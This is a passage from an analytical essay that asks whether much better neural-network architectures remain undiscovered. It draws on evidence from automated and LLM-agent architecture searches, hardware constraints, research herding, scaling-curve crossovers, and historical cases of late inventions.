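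More compute would not have helped if the search space left out the better architecture. In March 2017, three months before the transformer, Britz and colleagues reported using more than 250,000 GPU-hours to test different settings for recurrent translation models. That was about 2,600 times as many as it took to train the base transformer. The comparison leaves out the transformer team's failed experiments, but those probably used far less compute than the recurrent tests.

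### What a narrow failure shows

None of these searches could have found the transformer, so their failure to find it should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether such a design existed. The transformer improved language modelling within a year of 2016, when the tens of thousands of recurrent designs already tried could have been taken as evidence that little was left to gain.

Narrow searches give some indirect support to Byrnes's view that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a given approach. They keep finding that the best hand-made design is close to the best in its family, as the LSTM was among recurrent cells and DenseNet among convolutional networks. Primer is a partial exception, with a threefold or fourfold gain. These results also make another narrow search a poor way to look for a tenfold gain, which is more likely to come from a part that nobody has put in the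 search space.

### Language models as architecture researchers

Language models can loosen this limit because they write code for new designs instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that applied this approach to linear attention. The paper's original title described the result as an "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the program that beat a world champion at Go.

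ASI-Arch gave a language model notes from about 100 papers and summaries of its past experiments. The model proposed a design and wrote the code, another part of the system trained the network, and a third part analysed the result. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat the linear-attention model DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then enlarged about 150 of them to 340 million parameters. They reported that 105 were better than existing linear-attention models, and trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

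The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, 0.97 points more than DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which human researchers designed, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. In similar tests by Zhao and colleagues, repeated runs of one model typically differed by about 0.2 points, so the 0.97-point lead is probably not just luck. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points.

The paper's own figures give several reasons for caution:

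- The system had used eight of the tests to choose designs. On those, the five models beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points, but on the six new tests they were only 0.29 points ahead.
- The five models trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. A comparison with equal training time would have been less favourable.
- The main comparison includes no ordinary transformer, so it can't show whether any of the designs is a better choice than the standard one.
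- A language model classified only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 best designs as original. The rest came from published papers or from the system's earlier experiments.

Xu and colleagues also report that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and conclude that discoveries grow steadily with compute. But they counted a design as successful if it beat a fixed baseline, so a program with a constant success rate would produce the same growth even if its best design never improved. The average quality of the top 50 did keep rising, which is better evidence of progress, though it doesn't show that large gains would follow.

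ASI-Arch automatically discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. This was a sensible check, because a very low loss usually means that a bug lets the network see the token it is supposed to predict. But DeltaNet's loss in the small tests was about 4.39, and on the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times as much compute would lower that loss by about 11%. The conversion is rough, but if ASI-Arch had found a design that helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute, it might have discarded it as a mistake.

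A later paper, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), reports the same 1,773 rounds of search and the same 105 designs, so it doesn't look like an independent confirmation.

### Newer systems in 2026

Some newer systems use very little computing power for each experiment. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets a language model edit a training script, runs the result for five minutes on one graphics card, and keeps the change only if the score improves. This allows nearly 300 experiments a day, but it favours changes that help in the first five minutes of training, so it would probably miss a design that helps only at larger scale.

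*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) combines a language model with conventional search. The model first proposes whole designs, and results improve quickly but soon level off. It then divides its best design into replaceable parts, and a conventional search finds better combinations of them. In control experiments, most of the gain came from the architecture rather than the training recipe, unlike in the earlier findings about conventional search.

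The strongest result so far comes from Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They used 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave each a background in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Each agent kept private notes and could read a shared record of the results. In their 80 turns, the agents trained and tested 63 designs with about 150 million parameters each. Every design got the same training compute, so those that needed more compute per token were trained on less text.

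The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to a recent linear-attention model called Gated DeltaNet-2. The original memory is a matrix, and what the model reads from it depends on the query. The new memory is a vector that contributes the same information to every query, like the intercept in a straight-line fit. When a new token arrives, the network first updates the vector to reduce the prediction error, then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error.

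Four agents contributed to the design. One added the vector, another changed how the network learns what the vector represents, and a third, with the background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. A further revision updated the matrix first, which improved language modelling but weakened reasoning and retrieval. The fourth agent worked out from this failure that the vector should be updated first.

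Liu and colleagues then trained the design at 1.3 billion parameters on 87 billion tokens, far more text than ASI-Arch's finalists saw. It beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category:

| Test at 1.3 billion parameters | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding a planted fact in a long text | 66.86% | 67.29% |
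| Retrieval from real documents | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The drop in perplexity equals a fall of about 0.02 in the loss. On the curve from Gundlach and colleagues, that is equivalent to using roughly 1.2 times as much training compute, though again the conversion is very rough. The gains also changed with scale. The advantage in finding planted facts shrank from 4.0 points in the small model to 0.4 in the large one, while common-sense reasoning went from slightly worse to 1.9 points better. This comparison also doesn't include an ordinary transformer. Agents can therefore improve a recent human design, and the improvement can persist when the model is nine times larger, but it is about as large as the gains people have been finding.

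### What many more searchers would change

Companies could soon run far more of these agents than there are human researchers. If the agents tested 99 new designs for every one already tried, the earlier calculation for independent draws gives a 91% chance of at least a tenfold rise with a tail exponent of 1, and 50% with an exponent of 2. Finding nothing would then be much stronger evidence against a large gain than the human search has provided.

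But copies of one language model are unlikely to be independent, because they have learned from the same papers. When Liu and colleagues removed the agents' different backgrounds, the team found its best design on turn 22 of 80. That design scored 0.54 on the researchers' combined measure of improvement, compared with 1.04 for the full team. They ran each version only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a thousand identical agents might add only as much as a few independent searchers.

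A language model agent can write a new design in minutes, but testing it at a useful scale takes as much compute as testing a person's idea. If compute is already the limit, more agents will mostly produce more untested designs. They could still help by choosing better experiments, as the team of 16 may have done with only 63 trained models.

When compute is plentiful, AI agents make the amount of work a group can do depend less on how many people it has. Ten people with thousands of capable agents and enough chips to test their ideas might find a gain that would otherwise take thousands of person-years. The discovery would still take a lot of work, so even a small group would need a lot of money to pay for the agents and chips.

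## Do researchers look where large gains might be?

The argument from competition assumes that a large number of researchers covers the possible designs well. But a design might get little attention, however good it is, if it runs badly on the chips most researchers use or does badly on their usual tests.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is Hooker's main example. Ordinary processors (CPUs) can follow complicated instructions, but they are slow at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips (GPUs), which companies developed for video games and animation, happen to be very good at them. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network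 to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Chip designers now build AI chips around dense matrix multiplication, which combines two full grids of numbers. It keeps a chip busy because each number read is used in many operations. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations on 34 million input numbers, or roughly 4,096 operations per number read. Squaring every number in a matrix takes only one operation per number. If a chip can do 500 operations in the time it takes to read one number, it can multiply the matrices at full speed but square numbers at only 1/500 of full speed.

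Most of a transformer's work is dense matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs and other AI chips. Capsule networks suit these chips less well. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced them in 2017 to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. An ordinary unit outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a vector, which can describe an object's position and angle as well as its presence. Each capsule predicts the outputs of capsules in the next layer, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree. Hooker reports that capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips.

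Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, blame software as well as chips for this problem. AI programming tools rely on large, highly optimized routines, called kernels, for popular operations. Unusual operations have no such kernels, so they run slowly, and Barham and Isard think this discourages researchers from trying them.

Capsule networks might have failed on any chip, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know which ideas would have succeeded with different hardware. The example therefore shows that unusual designs are harder to test, but not that the field missed a large gain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that researchers now use the transformer's basic mechanism for text, image patches and sound, and connects this to the hardware lottery. But the transformer could also have spread this way because it is very good.

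Because of the hardware lottery, the argument from competition doesn't cover gains that current chips can't deliver. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the operations, but current chips run it at a twentieth of their usual speed. Its compute-equivalent gain is 10, but it takes twice as long to train. Nobody could profit from such a design today, so the fact that nobody uses one is little evidence that none exists.

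### Evidence of herding

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether AI research had become less varied. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints and used a statistical model to identify several hundred topics in them. They measured diversity in three ways. One measure takes each pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the papers together and then by the distance between the topics, and adds up the results for all pairs. With two topics, an even split of the papers gives shares that multiply to 0.25, while a split of 90% and 10% gives 0.09 and so counts as less diverse.

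Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research plateaued but did not clearly fall. On two of their three measures, it rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third, which ignores how many papers each topic has, generally levelled off earlier. Papers with company authors were less diverse than other papers on all three. Since 60% of the AI papers in their collection appeared after 2018, a large increase in research added little variety. The effective number of searchers therefore probably grew much more slowly than the number of researchers. But the study's topics include medical scans and law, so it measured the diversity of architectures only indirectly.

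Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, found a sharper change in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly papers were spread across the keywords using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 if one keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient barely changed until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. They also tracked 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 54% were into AI.

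This shows computer science concentrating on AI, but not whether AI research is concentrating on one architecture. A database researcher who moves into AI might add to the search for better designs. Lu and colleagues also found that AI produced new ideas at a higher rate than other fields after each breakthrough. They counted a noun as a new idea once it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years. They acknowledge that concentrating on a successful approach can be efficient, but worry that it leaves too little variety from which to build the next one.

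Large fields in general seem to favour established work. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |

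A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones. But in their supplementary information, they describe another explanation that they can't rule out. A young field may explore many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. In that case, researchers in large fields would concentrate on established work because it is good.

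A blog post about the 2021 PNAS study *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* calls the study's conclusion plausible but makes an exception for breakthroughs that individual researchers or small laboratories can check, such as deep learning. This exception covers many architectures, since anyone with a few GPUs can train a small model, but not designs whose advantage appears only in large models.

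VentureBeat reports that Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, told a conference in October 2025 that pressure from investors and competition between researchers had narrowed AI research despite record funding. He said anyone doing standard AI research had to assume that three or four other groups were doing something very similar. If he is right, 1,000 teams might be exploring only 200 to 250 ideas. He recalled that researchers before 2017 kept making small changes to recurrent networks, and he feared that researchers were now doing the same with transformers. He also thought the transformer was so good that it had stopped people from looking for something better.

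This is one person's impression, and Llion Jones co-founded a company, Sakana AI, that attracts researchers by offering them more freedom. In the recording of his talk, *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (Jones, 2026), he also says that plenty of interesting research is already happening. He claims only that the field has room for much more exploration.

### The incumbent's tuning advantage

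A researcher who does try a different design may still underestimate it. People have spent nine years learning which settings suit transformers, while a new design may get a few days of tuning.

Even experts can misjudge a familiar method if they don't use the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimizer, when they used batches larger than 128. Researchers long believed that this optimizer was inherently worse for transformers than Adam, which adjusts the size of the updates separately for each weight. In 2025, Srećković and colleagues found only a very small difference between the two optimizers with the right settings.

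One bad setting can hide a large gain. Dropout harmed Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM so much that making up for it would take roughly eight times as much compute, based on the LSTM curve they fitted. If a new design had a true gain of 3 but a similarly bad setting, a test would show a gain of about 0.4, and most researchers would abandon the design.

Suppose 5% of the possible combinations of settings allow a new design to show how good it is. Five random attempts have a 23% chance of including at least one such combination, and 20 attempts have a 64% chance. Researchers can train a transformer without this search because good settings for it are already public. The new design may also need different settings at each size. Gundlach and colleagues warn that finding the best way to scale another architecture might take as much work as it took for transformers.

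### A test that rejects the better design

A small test can also mislead when both designs have perfect settings. Suppose the reducible loss (the distance between the loss and its floor) falls as C^(−0.09) for an established design and as C^(−0.10) for a new one, where C is training compute. The two are equal at 10^19 FLOP. If the established design needs compute C′ to match the new design at compute C, then

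(C′/10^19)^(−0.09) = (C/10^19)^(−0.10)

so the new design's compute-equivalent gain is

C′/C = (C/10^19)^(1/9)

The table uses a reducible loss of 2.80 for the established design at 10^16 FLOP, about the same as that of the small transformers Gundlach and colleagues trained.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, established design | Reducible loss, new design | Gain of the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
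| 10^16 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 0.46 |
| 10^19 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 10^25 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 4.6 |

A researcher who tests both designs at 10^16 FLOP finds that the new one needs more than twice as much compute to match the established one, and has good reason to reject it. But at 10^25 FLOP, the established design would need 4.6 times as much compute to match the new one.

A gain of 4.6 is still below the tenfold threshold. If the new design's exponent were 0.105, its gain would be 10 at 10^25 but 0.32 at 10^16. If the crossing point stays the same, a design with a larger gain at large scale looks worse at small scale.

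Gundlach and colleagues call this general problem the difficulty of early identification. Developers may have to spend a lot on compute before they can tell that an innovation is transformative, so a shortage of compute could prevent discoveries as well as limit their use. But the transformer already beat the LSTM in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared, so it is not an example of a design that loses small tests. The Evolved Transformer's curve did cross the transformer's, but it was ahead in small runs and behind in larger ones.

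Laboratories can avoid the mistake by testing designs at several scales. In the example, the new design's reducible loss is 7.2% higher at 10^16 FLOP, 4.7% higher at 10^17 and 2.3% higher at 10^18, so a careful researcher would notice that it was catching up. But the difference between the exponents, 0.09 and 0.10, is smaller than the range in a study cited by Gundlach and colleagues, which measured exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers. Training both designs on the same text would remove some of this uncertainty.

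A laboratory could also test beyond the crossing point. At 10^21 FLOP, the new design's gain is 1.7, and a chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second would finish the run in about a month. A large company can easily afford that for one promising design, but not for every idea its researchers have. Researchers are therefore most likely to miss a gain because of crossing curves at the first stage of testing, when they use tiny models to decide which ideas to test in a bigger run.

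### Do rewards correct the search?

If everyone else works on transformers, a researcher who looks elsewhere has fewer rivals. A tenfold gain would also save $900 million on a $1 billion training run, so even a 1% chance of finding one would be worth $9 million. Investors have responded to these incentives by funding start-ups that want to replace the transformer.

However, the person who takes the risk may not get the reward. Klinger and colleagues describe a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even when society would be better off if some of them kept developing an alternative. Google's experience with the transformer fits this concern, since OpenAI built its GPT models on a design that Google had published.

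A new design can also earn money in a niche before it competes everywhere. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) reports that alternatives to ordinary attention have gained substantial ground on devices with little memory and computing power. Revenue from such devices can pay for the tuning and software that a design needs elsewhere. The survey also describes methods for converting a trained transformer to another architecture without retraining it from scratch, so trying an alternative takes less computation.

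Chips are also programmable, so researchers can write kernels for new operations, as they did for the delta rule in 2024. Hooker expected later chips or kernels to handle some techniques that the chips of 2020 ran badly, such as removing individual weights from a network. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would also create demand for the chips. Developing a completely new chip is a bigger risk, and few companies would take it for an unproven architecture. Hooker gives a typical cost of $30 million to $80 million and a development time of two to three years, and adds that a chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years.

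AI agents may reduce the work of writing kernels. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on kernels from real models. The agents' kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times faster in isolation, but they sped up complete models by at most 1.25 times, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. These agents had to beat kernels that developers already use in products. A researcher with an unusual design has an easier task, because the kernel only needs to be good enough for a fair test.

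### How to measure coverage

Better evidence could come from two groups that search separately. Suppose one finds 20 useful designs, the other finds 25, and 10 are the same. The second group found half of the first group's designs, so it has probably found about half of all the designs within reach. That implies a total of about 50, of which about 15 remain undiscovered. But groups that read the same papers will find more of the same designs, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Llion Jones says that several groups usually have the same idea, which could be because researchers have searched thoroughly or because they are all searching in the same places.

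Another test would measure how often researchers reject good designs. A laboratory could hide designs of known value among new proposals and see how many pass its usual small-scale tests. If most of the hidden designs fail, then finding no large gain among the designs it has tested is weak evidence that none exists. Hyper-connections are an informal example, since DeepSeek uses them even though they did poorly in a test of small models.

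Researchers could also choose rejected designs at random, tune each one thoroughly and measure its scaling exponent. If they tested 60 and none scaled better than the transformer, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all rejected designs do. They could still easily miss one excellent design among a thousand.

None of these tests would cover a principle that nobody has proposed. The most relevant evidence on that is how often researchers try new basic operations. Oliaro and colleagues chose 47 architectures to represent current models, then tried to rebuild all 499 architectures in a popular open library using only the operations in those 47. They rebuilt 472, and only 5 of the rest needed a genuinely new operation. The library mostly contains models that people considered worth sharing, so it leaves out many failed experiments. But it still suggests that researchers have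 searched new arrangements of familiar operations far more thoroughly than new operations.

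## How often are simple, valuable inventions found late?

Byrnes concedes that late breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, but he names exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Other popular examples are the bicycle and the flying shuttle, a device for weaving. A late invention counts against the argument from competition only if people could have made it earlier, would have wanted it then, and were paying many others to look for it. Most of the famous examples don't meet all three conditions.

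### The wheeled suitcase

Inventors were patenting ways to put wheels on heavy trunks in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to a curator writing in Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024). The curator therefore rejects the popular claim that astronauts reached the Moon before anyone patented a suitcase with wheels. Others, such as the artist Louis Ransom, who received a patent in 1867, designed cylindrical trunks that rolled like a wheel, but the curator found no advertisements for these trunks and no surviving examples.

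The website Retrowow lists two later patents, for a suitcase with wheels from 1921 and a folding wheeled support from 1929, but found no evidence that anyone sold either. The South China Morning Post reports another that Arthur Browning filed in 1969. Inventors had the idea repeatedly, but few travellers wanted it. Porters carried heavy luggage, and hand-held suitcases became common only with air travel, because aeroplanes couldn't take heavy trunks. Then airports grew, and passengers had to carry their bags much further.

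Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, tried to sell a wheeled suitcase in 1970. According to Time's *40 Years and Rolling*, New York department stores turned him down and called him crazy before Macy's took it. In RNZ's *How good ideas are ignored in an economy built for men* (2021), the journalist Katrine Marçal blames ideas about gender. She says stores expected men to find wheels unmanly, and expected women to travel with a man who would carry their bags. The Hagley curator agrees that men took pride in carrying their own suitcases, but adds that Sadow's design was top-heavy and hard to turn.

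The airline pilot Robert Plath fixed those faults in the late 1980s by putting two wheels on the short side of the suitcase and adding a telescoping handle. By then, companies had been able to sell wheeled suitcases for more than 15 years, but nobody had succeeded with this design. Plath's design is therefore a better example of an oversight than the wheels themselves. But the luggage industry probably paid few people to look for new designs, so the example is still very different from AI research.

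### The torpedo bat

An ordinary baseball bat is thickest near its tip, although batters try to hit the ball several inches closer to the handle. The torpedo bat has more wood there and less at the tip. It became famous on 29 March 2025, when the New York Yankees hit nine home runs in one game, many of them with torpedo bats.

Aaron Leanhardt, a former physics professor, developed the torpedo bat while working for the Yankees. He explains in *Meet the man behind the revolutionary 'Torpedo' bats* (2025) that players noticed they were trying to hit the ball with a part of the bat that wasn't the thickest. Asked why nobody had done this sooner, he said that players use the equipment they are given. This seems like a pure oversight, since anyone with a lathe could have made the bat and teams had strong reasons to look for any advantage.

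But players had tried similar shapes before. Heinie Groh helped design a "bottle bat" with a thin handle and a thick barrel in 1912–13, and CBS Sports' *The history of bats* suggests that it was the torpedo bat's ancestor. Front Office Sports reported that Ozzie Guillén, a former player and manager, told a radio station that he used a torpedo bat in 1986 and that such bats don't work.

The gain was also small. In *Studies of the Torpedo Bat*, Nathan, Smith and Russell (2026) describe the first laboratory tests, in which they fired balls at two standard and two torpedo bats and measured the rebound. All four had essentially the same peak performance, but the torpedo bats reached it about 0.6 inches closer to the hands, which helps batters who tend to hit the ball there. One torpedo bat also performed well over a slightly wider area, 2.7 inches instead of 2.4. The other had the same shape but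 no such advantage, so Nathan and colleagues suspect the difference came from natural variation in the wood.

The Yankees used high-speed cameras to find where on the bat each player usually hit the ball, according to Scientific American's *Why the New ‘Torpedo Bat’ Is Hitting It out of the Park*. Without such measurements, an earlier team would have found it harder to tell which players the bat suited.

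### The flying shuttle and the bicycle

A weaver makes cloth by passing a shuttle of thread back and forth between two sets of lengthwise threads. Before 1733, weavers did this by hand, so one person could weave cloth only as wide as their arms could reach. John Kay's flying shuttle ran along a track. The weaver pulled a cord, and a small block of wood knocked the shuttle to the other side. One person could then weave wide cloth, and weave it faster.

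Kay needed only wood and string to make the flying shuttle, and European weavers had used suitable looms since the Middle Ages. Demand was strong, since wool was England's most important industry. Weavers' fear of losing work and manufacturers' refusal to pay Kay came after the invention, so they can't explain why it came so late. The historian Anton Howes uses the flying shuttle to argue that the habit of trying to improve things was rare for most of history. If so, hardly any of the millions of people who used looms were looking for a better one.

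The bicycle developed in stages. In 1817, Karl von Drais built a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with their feet. Mechanics in France attached pedals to the front wheel in the 1860s. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so manufacturers built bigger wheels to go further per turn. A wheel 1.3 metres across covers about 4.1 metres per turn but puts the rider dangerously high. The safety bicycle of 1885 used a chain and gears to go as far per turn of the pedals with a much smaller wheel, and air-filled tyres followed in 1888.

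People could have built Drais's machine centuries earlier and added pedals long before the 1860s. But a practical bicycle also needed light wire wheels, good bearings, strong chains and reasonably smooth roads. Once a large industry existed, it went from pedals on the front wheel to the modern layout in about 20 years.

### What caused the delays?

The table lists an invention's early and late stages separately because they had different causes. The causes are judgements, and the dates when each invention became possible are approximate.

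| Invention | Possible from | Appeared | Who was looking | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels on luggage | Before 1800 | Patents by 1850, wide use from the 1980s | Scattered inventors | Little demand, then social resistance |
| Plath's suitcase | 1970s | Late 1980s | Luggage companies | Probably oversight |
| Torpedo bat | By the 1910s | 2023–2025 | Bat makers and teams | Small gain, some oversight |
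| Flying shuttle | Middle Ages | 1733 | Very few people | Few searchers |
| Drais's machine | Centuries earlier | 1817 | Very few people | Few searchers |
| Safety bicycle | About 1880 | 1885 | Many manufacturers | Missing parts |

According to DSHR's Blog (2025), Bitcoin (2008) combined parts from 1991 and 1992 with one major new rule for choosing between competing records. However, few people were being paid to invent a digital currency without a central operator. The nuclear chain reaction is closer to a real oversight by professional researchers. Enrico Fermi's group split uranium atoms in 1934 without realizing it, and nobody recognized fission until December 1938.

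A late invention is direct evidence against the argument from competition only if many people were paid to search the field and still missed it. The flying shuttle shows that a simple, valuable idea can remain undiscovered for centuries when almost nobody looks for it, but defenders of the argument already accept this. The suitcase shows that an industry can reject a good idea after someone proposes it, just as researchers can overlook a good design that is already published.

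### Simple finds that machine learning missed

Machine-learning researchers have overlooked several changes that take only a line or two of code.

With a residual connection, a block outputs x + F(x) instead of F(x), where x is its input and F is the calculation it performs. If that calculation doesn't help, training can push F towards zero, and the input passes through unchanged. He and colleagues found that without residual connections, a network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, even on the training images.

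Researchers in a busy field missed the idea of residual connections for one to three years, depending on when networks became deep enough to need them. The LSTM's memory cell had used addition in a similar way since 1997. In 2012, AlexNet had only eight layers with weights and could train without residual connections. By 2014, leading networks had about 20 layers, and adding more was becoming difficult. Highway networks and residual networks both appeared in 2015.

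The rectified linear unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, is equally simple. Fukushima's neocognitron used it in 1980, but most networks trained with backpropagation used smooth curves such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the training signal by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers these factors alone shrink it to less than a millionth. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it avoids this loss.

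Rectified units became popular between 2010 and 2012, about 25 years after backpropagation did. In 2011, Xavier Glorot and colleagues showed that deep networks with these units could train well without a separate pretraining stage, which many researchers had thought necessary. Few people worked on deep networks for most of those 25 years, and the delay was about five years if counted from the revival of interest in 2006.

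From January 2020 to March 2022, well-funded laboratories made their models too large and trained them on too little data. This 26-month mistake is the clearest case of oversight by such laboratories. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. It then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

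Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed the learning-rate schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had used. A model usually improves a lot near the end of its schedule, as the changes to its weights become small. Kaplan and colleagues had taken some measurements partway through long schedules, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Later researchers found other causes, including how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters in small models. Many experts accepted the original result because it came from a careful study, and checking it properly took hundreds of training runs.

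These cases show that a crowded field can miss simple improvements for a few years. None has a measured compute-equivalent gain of tenfold. Correcting the balance between model size and training data cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly four, and nobody seems to have measured the gain from residual connections in compute. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that researchers overlook moderate gains than that they overlook tenfold ones.

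### How common are large jumps in other technologies?

A few memorable examples can't show how often simple, valuable inventions are found late. The most systematic attempt to estimate how often sudden progress happens is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers looked for technologies that might have caused a jump, chose measures of performance for them, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. Suppose a record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it suddenly reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, which counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

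AI Impacts studied 38 trends and called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. They found 39 large jumps, but many came from trends with sparse or erratic data. Only 14, caused by ten events, were clear departures from the trend. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this share as a rough upper limit for technology in general. On average, each trend had a large, clear jump about once every thousand years.

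Grace (2020) describes the ten events and their possible causes in *Discontinuous progress in history*. She leaves open whether new insights cause more jumps than steady development of known methods, so the last column below is a judgement based on her descriptions.

| Event | What jumped | Did a new idea cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Unclear |
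| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | No, mainly one engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of messages | No, telegraphs already worked on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of messages | No, it replaced the failed first cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Probably not, it served an unusual military aim |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | No, aeroplanes gained enough range |
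| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Partly, a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | Yes, nuclear fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | No, rockets gained enough range |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | Yes, a new class of materials |

Only two or three of the ten events came from a new idea. The superconductor is the best parallel to an undiscovered architecture. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists had looked for warmer ones since 1911, and many thought a 1957 theory ruled out any above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). Most had searched metals and alloys. In 1986, two researchers found a ceramic superconductor, and within a year others found YBCO, a ceramic that still superconducts above 90 kelvin.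 AI Impacts estimated that this jump equaled 140 years of progress.

YBCO is also fairly easy to make by baking a mixture of powders in a furnace. So professional researchers had missed a large gain for decades because they were looking among the wrong materials. Someone who thinks a much better architecture depends on an unknown principle is predicting something similar.

The study's low rate of jumps is less relevant to architectures than it seems, because AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a ten-year jump would take a gain of nearly 1,700-fold, and a tenfold gain would be worth only about three years. The transformer's gain of 20- to 61-fold in published translation results is worth about four to five and a half years, so it would not have counted. AlexNet did not count either, although AI Impacts had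 only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

The distribution of the large jumps gives some support to the argument from competition. Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they contained 32 of the 39 large jumps. Six measured how well a product did its main job, and none of those had a large jump. People may work harder and more steadily to improve how well a product does its main job, which would leave less room for a sudden gain. Training efficiency is closer to a measure of that kind than to the size of a ship. But six trends is a very small sample, and Grace lists the effect of effort as a question for future research.

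### Remembered and missing cases

Nobody has a comparable rate for late inventions, which are different from sudden jumps. The transatlantic telegraph caused a huge jump soon after it became practical, while the wheeled suitcase came late but caused no such jump. A list of late inventions would overstate the rate because people remember the striking cases. If 1,000 simple inventions arrived promptly and ten arrived decades late, most popular accounts would be about those ten.

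Inventions that nobody has made yet have the opposite effect, and they matter more in a young field. Suppose that 100 simple improvements to neural networks became possible in 2012, and that each year researchers had a 5% chance of finding each one that was still missing. By 2026 they would have found about 51, after an average wait of nearly seven years. The average wait for all 100 would be 20 years, because it includes the 49 that would take longer to find.

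The known delays in machine learning, including the transformer's, are mostly about two to four years. A yearly chance of discovery of around 30% fits these delays better. At that rate, the average wait would be a little over three years, and researchers would have found nearly all 100 improvements by now.

But some improvements may be harder to find than others. Suppose 50 have a 30% chance of being found each year and the other 50 have only a 0.5% chance. By 2026, researchers would have found nearly all of the easy ones and three or four of the hard ones. The average wait for those they had found would still be only about three and a half years, yet about 47 would remain undiscovered. About once every four years, researchers would find another improvement that had been possible since 2012.

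## Does the brain's learning efficiency show that large gains remain?

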